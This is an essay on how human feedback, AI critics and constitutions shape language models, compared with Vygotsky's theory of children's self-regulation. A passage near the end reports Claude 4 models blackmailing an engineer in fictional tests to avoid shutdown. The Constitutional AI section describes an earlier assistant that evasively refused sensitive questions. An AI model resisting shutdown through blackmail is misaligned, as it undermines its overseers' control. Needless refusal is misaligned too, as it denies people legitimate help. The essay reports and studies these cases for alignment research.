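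Saunders and colleagues took the gap as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their criticisms. They also gave a less interesting explanation, which is that a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor and lower its estimate without having found a flaw in the summary it is judging.

On either explanation, the gap matters for the comparison with children. A preference model only has to tell good answers from bad ones, which it can do without producing an explanation of the difference. The girl who asks herself where the piece goes, by contrast, has put her guidance into words. Training on ratings could therefore make a model good at recognizing quality but leave it poor at writing critiques.

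The study also included a model trained in the style of InstructGPT, with no practice in writing criticisms. Its criticisms were less helpful than the specialised model's, but more helpful than Saunders and colleagues expected. A model trained with human feedback on other tasks can therefore have some skill at criticism, but the test didn't include the base model, so it doesn't show that the feedback produced the skill.

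Two years later, OpenAI used ratings to train a critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that finds errors in code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked their own description alongside three machine-written criticisms. OpenAI trained a preference model on these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that scored well under that model.

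This worked better than asking people to rate criticisms of unmodified code. Raters who already knew about a real bug could see which criticisms had found it, and they agreed with one another more often.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a bigger model without this training would need about 30 times as much pretraining to catch as many inserted bugs.

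CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors who saw its critique found a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating in only 6% of cases. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged something. CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT did. People working with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the critic did by itself.

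CriticGPT's criticisms were meant for the raters. McAleese and colleagues state that work of this kind aims to help a human judge, not to make the criticised model more capable. In the system they had in mind, the critic would write that a file check is insecure, a contractor would read this and lower the answer's rating, and the policy would receive a lower score. The explanation would stop at the contractor. (They did not train a policy this way, because of the expense, and assumed that better bug-finding would lead to better training.)

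### Critics trained on what happens next

In more recent work, the criticism goes to another model rather than a human rater, and that model tries to improve its answer. Researchers can then train critics by looking at the revisions instead of asking people whether each criticism is good.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic when people or models would prefer the revisions that follow its criticism. *RefCritic* (2025) adds a reward for correctly judging whether a solution is right. It reports that supervised fine-tuning alone did not produce thorough criticisms of mathematical solutions. *Critique-RL* (2025) also trains for accurate judgement and helpful advice, in two stages of reinforcement learning.

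Judging a criticism by the revision can reward the critic even when the second model ignored the criticism and fixed the answer on its own. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three kinds of reward for writing tasks that have no checkable answer. The first scores the criticism alone, on points such as whether it is specific and accurate. The second scores only whether the answer improved. The third scores the whole exchange: whether the criticism identified a real weakness, whether the revision addressed it, and whether that part of the answer got better.

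This last reward resembles Wood's idea that a tutor's help is a hypothesis, which the learner's next move tests. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, however, only the critic learns from the test. The model that receives the critique uses it to revise its answer but is not trained, so it is no better prepared for the next question.

Other work trains the model that receives the criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model for correcting wrong answers after criticism, and also accounts for cases where it abandons a right answer because the critic objected. On three sets of science questions, this raised a small model's average accuracy after criticism from 38% to 51%, compared with 42% for the best of the other training methods.

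A critic can also help a model more capable than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), criticism from a weaker model raised a stronger model's first-try accuracy on a set of hard science questions only slightly, from 50.5% to 52.0%, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 16 tries rose from 84% to 90%. A weak critic can be useful because finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding it, although some of the gain may come simply from trying again.

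### Learning by writing criticisms

A model can also learn from written critiques by being trained to produce them. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) gave models a question and an answer that was often wrong, and trained them to write a critique of the answer. They used the supervised fine-tuning loss, with 50,000 critiques written by GPT-4o as the targets in place of human answers. At test time, the models answered mathematics questions without writing critiques.

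| Model | Average score before training | After imitating answers (best version) | After writing criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when Wang and colleagues trained it only on short critiques. This suggests that the models did not gain just from having more text to learn from, though critiques tend to be longer than answers. The critiques did not need to be perfect, since about a fifth of those the researchers checked by hand contained mistakes.

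Writing criticisms of other people's mathematics improved the models' own mathematics, but it did not make them reliable critics of their own work. When Wang and colleagues had them criticise and revise their answers before giving a final one, they did worse than when they answered directly. They missed real errors and found fault with correct solutions.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training on short criticisms lowers the performance of models that already reason at length before answering. Training models on criticisms of their own solutions worked better, and they became better at leaving correct answers unchanged. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a version of this training in which a model attempts a task, criticises the attempt and tries again. The model then trains on the criticisms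 and revisions that led to a correct solution, so an automatic check replaces part of the teacher's feedback.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a tutor commenting on a pupil's own work. The students were models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as changing a flight booking or finding a product in an online shop. A student attempted each task, and an expert model reviewed its steps. For each wrong step, the expert explained the mistake and gave the step the student should have taken. The student then trained on the expert's words, with its own mistake still in the input.

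The researchers also trained students on only the explanations or only the corrected steps. For the smallest Gemma model, success on the customer-service tasks was 24.5% before training, 37.0% after training on corrections, 42.6% after training on explanations and 46.6% after training on both. Training on explanations worked better than training on corrections in all eight combinations of student and task, by 5 points on average. One combination had a gap of nearly 18 points, and without it the average would be about 3. The consistency is still impressive, because the students trained only on explanations had never trained on the right move for the steps they got wrong.

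Demonstrations gave mixed results. In the online shop, student models trained on the expert's runs succeeded only 15–19% of the time, worse than before training, because they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. In customer service, however, demonstrations worked better than explanations and corrections together for two of the three students. So commenting on a student's mistakes is not always the best way to teach it, although the comments contain information that the other kinds of help leave out.

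The benefit of the expert's criticism depended heavily on the correct solution and the marking criteria, which the expert normally had. Without them, the students' success rates fell by 7.5 points on average. A teacher with this information did not need to be more capable than the student. When the largest Gemma model used it to criticise its own steps, the model improved by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in the shop.

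### Which of these is most like adult speech?

When a mother says "Look at the colour of that edge", she tells her daughter what is wrong and where to look, and implies what to check next time. Her daughter can later say the same words to herself. Training resembles this more closely when the text the model trains on includes more of the helper's explanation.

| Form of help | What the helper produces | What the model in training learns from |
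|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A finished answer | Every word of the answer |
| Rating | A choice between answers | One score for each answer |
| Criticism for a rater, as with CriticGPT | An explanation of what is wrong | One score for each answer |
| Criticism as training text, as in Zeng and colleagues' study | An explanation of what is wrong | Every word of the explanation, after its own mistake |

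Written criticism most resembles adult speech, but only when the learner trains on it. Most of the critics described here were used for other purposes, such as helping raters or improving a single answer. When the learner did train on written criticism, a model had usually written it, so the training most like adult speech is mostly not human feedback. Rating, the best-known kind of human feedback, resembles adult speech least.

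In some cases, however, a person's words do affect what the model learns. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person commented on a model's answer, and the model produced several revisions. A scoring function picked the revision that made best use of the comment, and the developers trained a model to produce it from the original request. The final training text contained the improved answer but not the comment, so the model practised following advice but not giving it. Saunders and colleagues' model did practise giving it, since it trained on thousands of human criticisms. It is the clearest case here of people supplying the words that a model later applied to its own work.

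A developer could also have a model criticise its answers against written principles, as in Constitutional AI, or judge its own answers during training. People then no longer write each comment.

### A parent is not a reward function

A critic could object that a reward and a remark differ in kind, while the comparison so far has treated a reward as a less detailed way of giving the same guidance. Suppose a father tells his daughter that she can't have a biscuit before dinner. She might accept his reason, obey because she wants to please him, or wait until he leaves the kitchen. What she learns depends on how she interprets him and on what she wants, and he can't directly make her less likely to want a biscuit.

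The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes a similar view of childhood in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He treats a person as having a reward function in their own head and settling over time into the thoughts and actions that satisfy it best. Children who spend a lot of time with their parents learn what satisfies that function when their parents are around. Parents are an important part of the world the child learns in, but they don't set the reward.

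In RLHF, developers do set it. If the preference model gives an answer a low score, training adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make such answers less likely. This adjustment does not depend on the policy interpreting the score, which in the standard procedure is not part of the text it receives. On this view, the rater is less like the mother than like whatever in a child makes approval feel good.

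If that is right, RLHF may resemble Vygotsky's account in the order of events but not in the process. The child Wertsch describes has to work out what her mother's directions mean, and nothing in the RLHF formula corresponds to that. The same objection applies to demonstrations, because supervised fine-tuning also changes the weights directly, whether or not the lesson would have been useful to the model.

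Feedback training adjusts weights that already hold what the model learned from its pretraining text. A reward for following an English instruction could strengthen a narrow habit of answering that kind of English sentence or a general tendency to do what the user asks, depending on how the model already represents instructions.

InstructGPT gives some support for this. Its training data was more than 96% English and included very few questions about code, yet the model could summarise code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it had generalised the idea of following instructions. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, which fits the view that the feedback drew on existing abilities. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from informal probing.

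Written feedback depends even more clearly on what the model understands. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tested whether models could use a comment to remove offensive words from a sentence. Given equally clear comments, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the smallest model in its family succeeded about 1% of the time. A method that trains on the revisions can therefore teach only the feedback that the model managed to apply.

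Conversation can also teach a model without changing its weights. Patania, Annese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Pedagogy*, had one copy of GPT-4o teach another about invented alien species, in conversations inspired by Vygotsky. The pupil then had to identify a secret species out of eight by asking yes-or-no questions. It needed 5.2 questions on average after a structured explanation, and 12.8 after a conversation in which it asked all the questions and the teacher gave no overview. A copy with the full description of the species in its instructions needed 7, so how the teacher organised the facts seems to have mattered too. The pupil received the lesson as text it had to interpret, and could use it only while the conversation remained in its context.

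The reply answers half of the objection. It shows that a model's existing understanding affects what it learns from feedback, much as a child's does, but it doesn't show that the model is in a position like the girl's in the kitchen. She has wants of her own, and her father's remark has to appeal to them or work around them. A trained model may have something like goals, but a reward can change them along with everything else, without having to appeal to them.

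That difference matters less for Vygotsky's claim about sources than it first seems. In his pointing example, the mother shapes the gesture only by responding to the child's failed reach. Ratings could also shape a model's standards without words. The raters would then be the source of a standard that none of them had described to the model.

But ratings contain no words, so they cannot teach a model how to word a criticism. If people have given a model only ratings and demonstrations of good answers, it must get that wording elsewhere, such as from its pretraining text or the written principle in its instructions.

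## What human feedback contributes to Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a good test of the comparison with children, because its model learned from people's ratings before it criticised its own answers in words. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used the method to train an assistant to avoid harm without asking anyone to label harmful answers. Their previous assistant had learned from human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it often answered sensitive questions with something like "I can't answer that". Raters had rewarded such answers, which are harmless but useless. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections and follow rules that people could read, since nobody can work out a policy by reading tens of thousands of ratings.

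### One question, from first answer to final reward

When the researchers asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, a model they had trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone recommended a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack.

The researchers then add an instruction to the conversation, asking the model to identify how its answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers next ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The model goes through this cycle four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

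Next, the researchers fine-tune a base model on the wifi question followed directly by the revised answers. The fine-tuned model then writes two new answers to the question. A separate model reads both, along with a principle for choosing the less harmful answer, and picks one.

The model expresses this choice as a probability for each option. If it gives A 80% and B 20%, those numbers become the target for the preference model. In the formula for paired comparisons, they correspond to a score difference of about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 4. A 55% preference corresponds to a difference of only 0.2, so a slight preference affects the scores less than a strong one. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the preference model scores highly, as in RLHF.

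| Step | Model that acts | Human comparisons behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering, criticising and revising | Helpful RLHF model | Helpfulness only |
| Learning from the revisions | Base model | None directly, but it imitates the helpful RLHF model |
| Choosing between two answers | Base model, or the helpful RLHF model in the version with written reasoning | None, or helpfulness only |
| Scoring answers | Preference model | Helpfulness, mixed with AI comparisons for harm |
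| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model | Helpfulness, through the preference model's scores |

No model in the table learned from a human comparison about harm. People contributed in other ways, though. The researchers wrote the principles, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 questions meant to provoke harmful answers. (A base model produced the other 140,335 after seeing examples.)

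### What the critic gained from its raters

Training on helpfulness ratings made the critic more likely to follow instructions, which a base model does not do reliably. Bai and colleagues write that their method "bootstraps" the instruction-following abilities of a helpful RLHF model, and they cite earlier experiments in which RLHF significantly improved those abilities.

When Bai and colleagues wanted a model only to choose between two answers, they used a base model. When they wanted it to reason in writing first, they switched to the helpful RLHF model, because it typically wrote better reasoning. This fits the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting a flaw and stating it. A model may need no human feedback to tell which answer is worse, but feedback seems to help it explain why.

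Even so, the helpful model at first sometimes wrote a revision when asked for a critique, or a critique when asked for a revision. The researchers solved this by putting examples of critiques and revisions into its prompt. These examples resemble the mother's "Where does this piece go?" more than any rating does, because they contain the kind of words that the model has to produce. Bai and colleagues count them as part of the human supervision, but they aren't feedback, since the researchers prepared them before the model had answered anything.

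The evidence supports calling human ratings an enabling condition for AI self-critique. Bai and colleagues describe a suitable starting point as "any model trained to follow instructions", which leaves room for other ways of acquiring that skill. They also expected that extensive prompting could get a base model to follow instructions without human feedback, but left that to later work. Since all their critic models had been through RLHF, their experiment can't show that RLHF was necessary.

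### The raters taught helpfulness, and the critic judged harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, because a model that does whatever users ask will also help them do harm. Bai and colleagues measured this on 64 hand-picked prompts held out of training, and found that the model trained only on helpfulness ratings became more harmful as training went on. The wifi answer that the critic criticizes is therefore the sort of answer that the critic's own training on helpfulness ratings had made more likely.

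"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" starts with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app. When prompted to identify what was harmful about its answer, the model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy. Human feedback may be the reason the model answers the critique prompt at all, but it isn't where the model learned that such hacking invades privacy.

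The wifi critique gives two reasons, that hacking may be illegal and that it invades the neighbour's privacy. The request listed "illegal" among the faults to look for but did not mention privacy. The model had to get the privacy concern from somewhere else, such as its pretraining text or the examples in its prompt.

Pretraining is a plausible source, because base models could already recognize many kinds of harm. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers, including 217 harder pairs they had written themselves, mostly about subtle harms. Larger base models chose the right answer more often, especially when they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested that models larger than the study's largest, which had 52 billion parameters, would rival preference models trained on several hundred thousand human ratings.

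When people rate answers for harm, their ratings can pass on a standard of harm to the model. The evasive assistant's raters rewarded evasion, perhaps without meaning to, and it became evasive. The final Constitutional AI model learned about harm from AI comparisons, and it was "virtually never evasive". Comparing the two models comes close to the experiment that would identify a formative source, but they also differed in where they started. The Constitutional AI model had trained on revised answers before reinforcement learning, whereas the evasive one started from a base model. The result also concerns how the models answered users, not how they criticised themselves. Still, it suggests that human ratings can shape a model's standards, and that Constitutional AI removed the harm ratings that would have shaped the final model's.

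People gave the critic a standard of harm through the principles. A principle is more like adult speech than a rating is, because it consists of words that the critic reads. But people wrote it without seeing the answer in question, so it is more like a notice on a classroom wall than a teacher's remark. If anyone plays the adult when the critic condemns the wifi answer, it is the people who wrote the principles and the critique request, not the raters.

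### The critic is not the model that learns

In Vygotsky's account, the girl who asks herself where the piece goes is the same girl who gets better at puzzles. In Constitutional AI, the helpful RLHF model does the criticising and a base model does the learning. (The paper's abstract refers to fine-tuning "the original model", but the method section specifies a pretrained one.)

The base model also never trains on the critiques. Four revisions for each of the 182,831 harmful prompts produced about 731,000 revised answers, and each went into the training data with its prompt but without the critique that led to it. The model could learn to write good answers from this data, but the data would not show how the problems in earlier answers were found.

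The human ratings also influence the base model indirectly. To keep it helpful, Bai and colleagues also trained it on the helpful RLHF model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests, with two answers per request. The raters had shaped those answers, so the base model picked up some of the raters' preferences by imitation.

In support of the parallel, the two models are closely related, because the helpful model also started as a pretrained one, and a developer could easily fine-tune the critic instead. But if the learner is never trained on the critiques, self-criticism can affect it only by changing the answers it copies. Whether the trained model keeps any habit of self-criticism is a separate question.

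### How much the critiques mattered

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique first. They scored both kinds of revision with a preference model trained on human ratings of harm. Revisions that followed a critique generally scored better for small models. The paper's text reports no noticeable difference for large models, although the graph's caption describes the critiqued revisions as always slightly better. Either way, most of the improvement in the large models did not depend on writing a critique.

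Many of the critiques were also wrong. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model suggests taking small items at busy times. The first critique reasonably faults this answer for giving practical advice on committing a crime, and the first revision advises against stealing and mentions food banks. The second critique calls that revision perfect. The third says the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth says that discussing the law may be too intense for young children, although the conversation doesn't mention children. The first revision had already removed the harmful advice, and the later ones mostly changed the wording.

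This weakens the comparison with private speech, because Vygotsky thought that a child's words guide what she does next. If a critique describes the answer wrongly but the revision is fine anyway, the critique looks more like commentary than a guide. The revision request can guide the revision without the critique, since it lists the kinds of content to remove.

A supporter of Vygotsky could argue that a large model that gains little from a written critique might resemble an older child who has become competent enough to do the puzzle in silence. But the child once needed to talk aloud and gradually stopped needing to, whereas the large models in this test were just bigger and had not previously depended on written critiques. The preference model's scores also can't show whether anything like a silent critique went on inside them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments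 partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

Self-critique accounted for only part of the final model's harmlessness. After fine-tuning on the revisions, the model was less harmful than the helpful RLHF model but more harmful than the one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It became less harmful than the latter only after reinforcement learning with AI comparisons. In the standard version, those comparisons came from a base model that had received no human feedback and wrote no critiques.

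In the version with written reasoning, the helpful RLHF model made the comparisons, and the final assistant was slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful. The reasoning usually ended in near certainty, and training on these verdicts led to extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, so a 98% preference for answer A counted as 60%. This version comes closest to the parallel, because a model shaped by human ratings explains its judgements in words before they are used to train another model. But only the capped probability is used to train the preference model, and the explanation is lost, as it was with CriticGPT.

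### Human ratings at the end of training

Constitutional AI uses human ratings again after the self-critique, unlike the story of the child, in which the mother steps back and the child takes over. The preference model used in the last stage was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so people supplied about 43% of the comparisons.

The AI judged harm, while people continued to judge helpfulness. If a mother stopped reminding her son to be careful on the stairs but still corrected his manners, we would say at most that he had taken responsibility for the stairs. Even this comparison overstates the handover, because Bai and colleagues used AI labels for harm from the start and never had human raters teach this model about harm first.

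"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that the work still relied on human supervision in the form of helpfulness labels. Its stated aim was to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, not to eliminate it. The paper also suggests training models to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate answers, but leaves this for later. Saunders and colleagues had already tried such training with summaries. It would have made the feedback much more like an adult's guidance.

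### Is following instructions the skill that matters?

The best defence of the parallel is that parents teach a child to listen to a question, take it seriously and answer it, and she can later use that ability to answer questions they never asked and apply standards they never taught her. Helpfulness training likewise teaches a model to follow instructions, and "criticise your last answer" is an instruction. On this view, it doesn't matter that the raters never judged harm, because every critique relies on the ability to follow instructions that they taught the model.

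Some evidence supports the reply. InstructGPT and the similarly trained model in Saunders and colleagues' study showed some skill at kinds of request that were rare in their training. Bai and colleagues' word "bootstraps" describes the same kind of transfer, from ordinary requests to requests for self-criticism.

This explains well how the critic came to work, but it supports only the claim that human feedback enabled self-critique. Janet's law involves more than becoming ready to respond, because the girl starts asking herself her mother's question. The helpfulness raters never asked the model a question that it later asked itself. The researchers put the question into the prompt each time, and the raters' feedback produced a model that would answer it.

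The raters may still have influenced how the critic answered. If they tended to prefer thorough and confident answers, a model trained on their choices might write thorough, confident critiques that find a fault whether or not there is one, as the third and fourth grocery critiques do. But the wording of the request could also be the cause, because asking a model how its answer is harmful implies that it is. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two critics on the choices of raters with different tastes and give both critics the same requests. If the critiques differed in the same way as the tastes, the raters would have helped shape the critic's manner, even if its ideas about harm came from elsewhere.

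### How principles enter Claude's training in 2026

Anthropic has changed both the principles and the way it uses them. Its short April 2023 summary, *Constitutional AI*, described the method as partly replacing RLHF and noted that Claude used different principles from those in the research paper. In 2024, Anthropic gave Claude "character training" that favoured broad traits, such as a commitment to telling the truth, over narrow opinions.

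The current approach dates from January 2026. According to *Living constitutions*, the original constitution had fewer than 350 words, whereas *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is more than 80 pages long and consists largely of reasons.

The 2023 constitution for Claude came in between, and *Living constitutions* (2026) traces part of it to rules that DeepMind wrote for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. Anthropic said it moved away from a list of principles because a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to exercise good judgement in new situations.

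Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, said in a March 2026 talk that its use in creating and grading training data is more important than its use as instructions to a model. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude uses the constitution to produce material that teaches the document, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings serve the same purpose as the AI comparisons of 2022.

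*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how these materials fit together as of May 2026. Claude trains first on model-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on good answers to difficult questions, and then with reinforcement learning in various settings. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text, so training on them is closer to reading stories to a child than to correcting her.

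Anthropic made these changes after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude 4's training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had been RLHF on chat conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training had been enough for chatbots but not for models acting as agents.

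The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the preference model from RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model was a poor judge of such situations. The rate fell to about 3% when they instead used instructions to draw out more ethical reasoning in the answers, then removed the instructions before training. Zeng and colleagues' students had likewise gained more from explanations than from corrected steps.

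A smaller set of examples did about as well, although it looked much less like the tests. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude drafts an answer, then reviews the conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit. The rate of misbehaviour was about 1% with that last step and 19% without it.

The result from Kutasov and colleagues doesn't contradict the 2022 finding that critiques made little difference to large models, because the two experiments removed different things. Bai and colleagues left out the critique but kept the revision, while Kutasov and colleagues left out the whole review and rewrite. The later result shows that revising answers against a constitution can matter a great deal, but not that the model has to write a criticism first.

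The newer procedure is closer to the child's case in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 trained on answers it had rewritten itself, and those answers included reasons for their advice. But the reasons came from a model reading the constitution, not from a person commenting on the model's work. Human feedback again played an enabling role, having helped to make Claude Sonnet 4 a capable reviser.

Researchers outside Anthropic can build a similar process with very little human labelling. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 writes documents about a constitution, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answers questions with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers keep the answers whose reasoning fits the constitution and train on them without those instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges new answers against the constitution, and its verdicts are used as the reward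 for reinforcement learning. At no stage does a person rate an answer or the model in training critique its own draft. Any human feedback enters the process only through models that had already been trained.

Askell and colleagues compare shaping Claude to raising a child, but add that Anthropic has a commercial incentive and much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child. They also credit several Claude models with feedback on the constitution and, in many cases, with first drafts of its text. Earlier models therefore helped write the document that will guide later ones, though people still decide what it says.

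## Can a model criticise itself without earlier human feedback?

A single model could show that self-critique doesn't require human feedback if it found fault with its own answers and improved them without any person ever having written it a sample answer, rated its answers or commented on them. The critic models in Constitutional AI don't qualify, because they had all been through RLHF. Other researchers have tried to leave people out of training, usually to avoid the expense of human labels rather than to test Vygotsky's theory.

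### Early attempts to do without ratings

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues wrote that the self-critique in Constitutional AI "necessitates RLHF warm-up". They did not test this, and Bai and colleagues had been more cautious, saying that any model trained to follow instructions might work. Sun and colleagues instead built Self-Align, which starts from Meta's base model LLaMA-65b.

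The base model first generates many requests from 175 sample tasks and 20 kinds of question it is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events. It then answers each request using a prompt that contains 16 principles and five worked examples. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. Before answering, the assistant writes a private note that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge apply. Next, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the answers, without the principles, examples or notes. Finally, they train it on longer answers, because the earlier ones were too brief.

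People wrote fewer than 300 lines for all this, whereas InstructGPT used about 77,000 annotations. The finished model, Dromedary, chose the less harmful of two answers 91% of the time in a test, compared with 71% for LLaMA and 95% for ChatGPT. GPT-4, as judge, rated Dromedary's answers above those of Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, but below ChatGPT's. Dromedary sometimes made up facts, which broke its own principles.

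Sun and colleagues' method comes close to a counterexample, but the model applies its principles before it answers and never reviews a draft. Similarly, a child who says "edges first" before she touches the jigsaw is regulating herself, not criticising her work. Sun and colleagues left Constitutional AI-style self-critique for future work. Their method also uses human demonstrations, though only five worked examples.

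Tan, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Criticism*, dropped the ratings but kept the demonstrations. They fine-tuned Bloomz on about 7,500 human-written answers, then had it write two answers to each new request. A person labelled ten such pairs as examples, and the model chose the more helpful, honest and harmless answer in the rest. The researchers trained the model on its choices, had it practise improving on the answers it had rejected, and trained it on the improved answers. GPT-3.5 scored the resulting model 3.87 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.93 for a model trained with RLHF and 3.56 for one trained only on the demonstrations.

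Despite the method's name, the model makes judgments but never writes a criticism. Most of its ability to judge seems to have come before the self-training. After training on the demonstrations alone, the model agreed with the human choices in an Anthropic dataset 77.8% of the time, and the self-training raised this only to 79.7%.

In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) claimed that AI feedback could fully replace RLHF. Their preference model scores each answer against written principles, so developers can change its standards by editing those principles. The paper reports that the resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, was trained with six human demonstrations and no human preferences. But the researchers first trained the preference model on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and 160,000 more preferences from a public forum.

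That undermines the announcement, but not all of the evidence. Before any training with the preference model, Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of ten. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons, scored 6.88. Training with the preference model then raised Dromedary-2's score to 7.37. So six demonstrations and a list of principles were enough to match Llama-2-Chat on this test, and the borrowed human ratings could have affected only the later gain of about half a point.

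These projects showed that developers could replace a great deal of human feedback, but none had a model criticise its own draft before it had been trained on human feedback.

### Rewards from an answer key

Stronger evidence came from mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations first. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program checked each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code on test cases, and rewarded the correct ones. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer.

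The training method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Checking therefore becomes more common if solutions that include a check are right more often, even though checking isn't rewarded directly.

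R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to stop partway through them. In one, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and then rechecked the algebra.

Guo and colleagues suspect that human demonstrations would have hindered the model, because the answers people write often leave out reflection and checking.

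R1-Zero learned to catch its own mistakes even though nobody demonstrated, rated or commented on an answer during its training. It did have an external regulator, because a program with an answer key corrected it. But at least for mathematics and code, R1-Zero is strong evidence against the claim that people must do the correcting during training.

### Where the habit of checking came from

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero, already showed some of the habit before training with rewards. When Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 mathematics problems in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, its responses included "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". One solution, about Pascal's triangle, includes the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking."

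R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective solutions weren't necessarily more accurate. The increasing length of its solutions is also weak evidence that it was reflecting more. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each solution's penalty by its length, so a wrong solution of 2,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 200. Training can therefore favour long wrong solutions over short ones.

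How often a base model reflects depends on the model. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports spontaneous self-reflection in only about 0.6% of one pretrained model's attempts at mathematics problems. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested partly trained versions of the OLMo-2 model by giving them reasoning with planted errors. The models showed some ability to recover in about 64% of task attempts, but they seldom remarked on the error. On one coding task, such remarks appeared earlier in pretraining than successful corrections.

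Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced a single word, "wait", through the training histories of many open models.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, from a base model that lacks the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
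| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In OLMo-3, a later model in the same series, the word was almost absent after the main part of pretraining, but it appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after the next stage, whose data included written-out reasoning.

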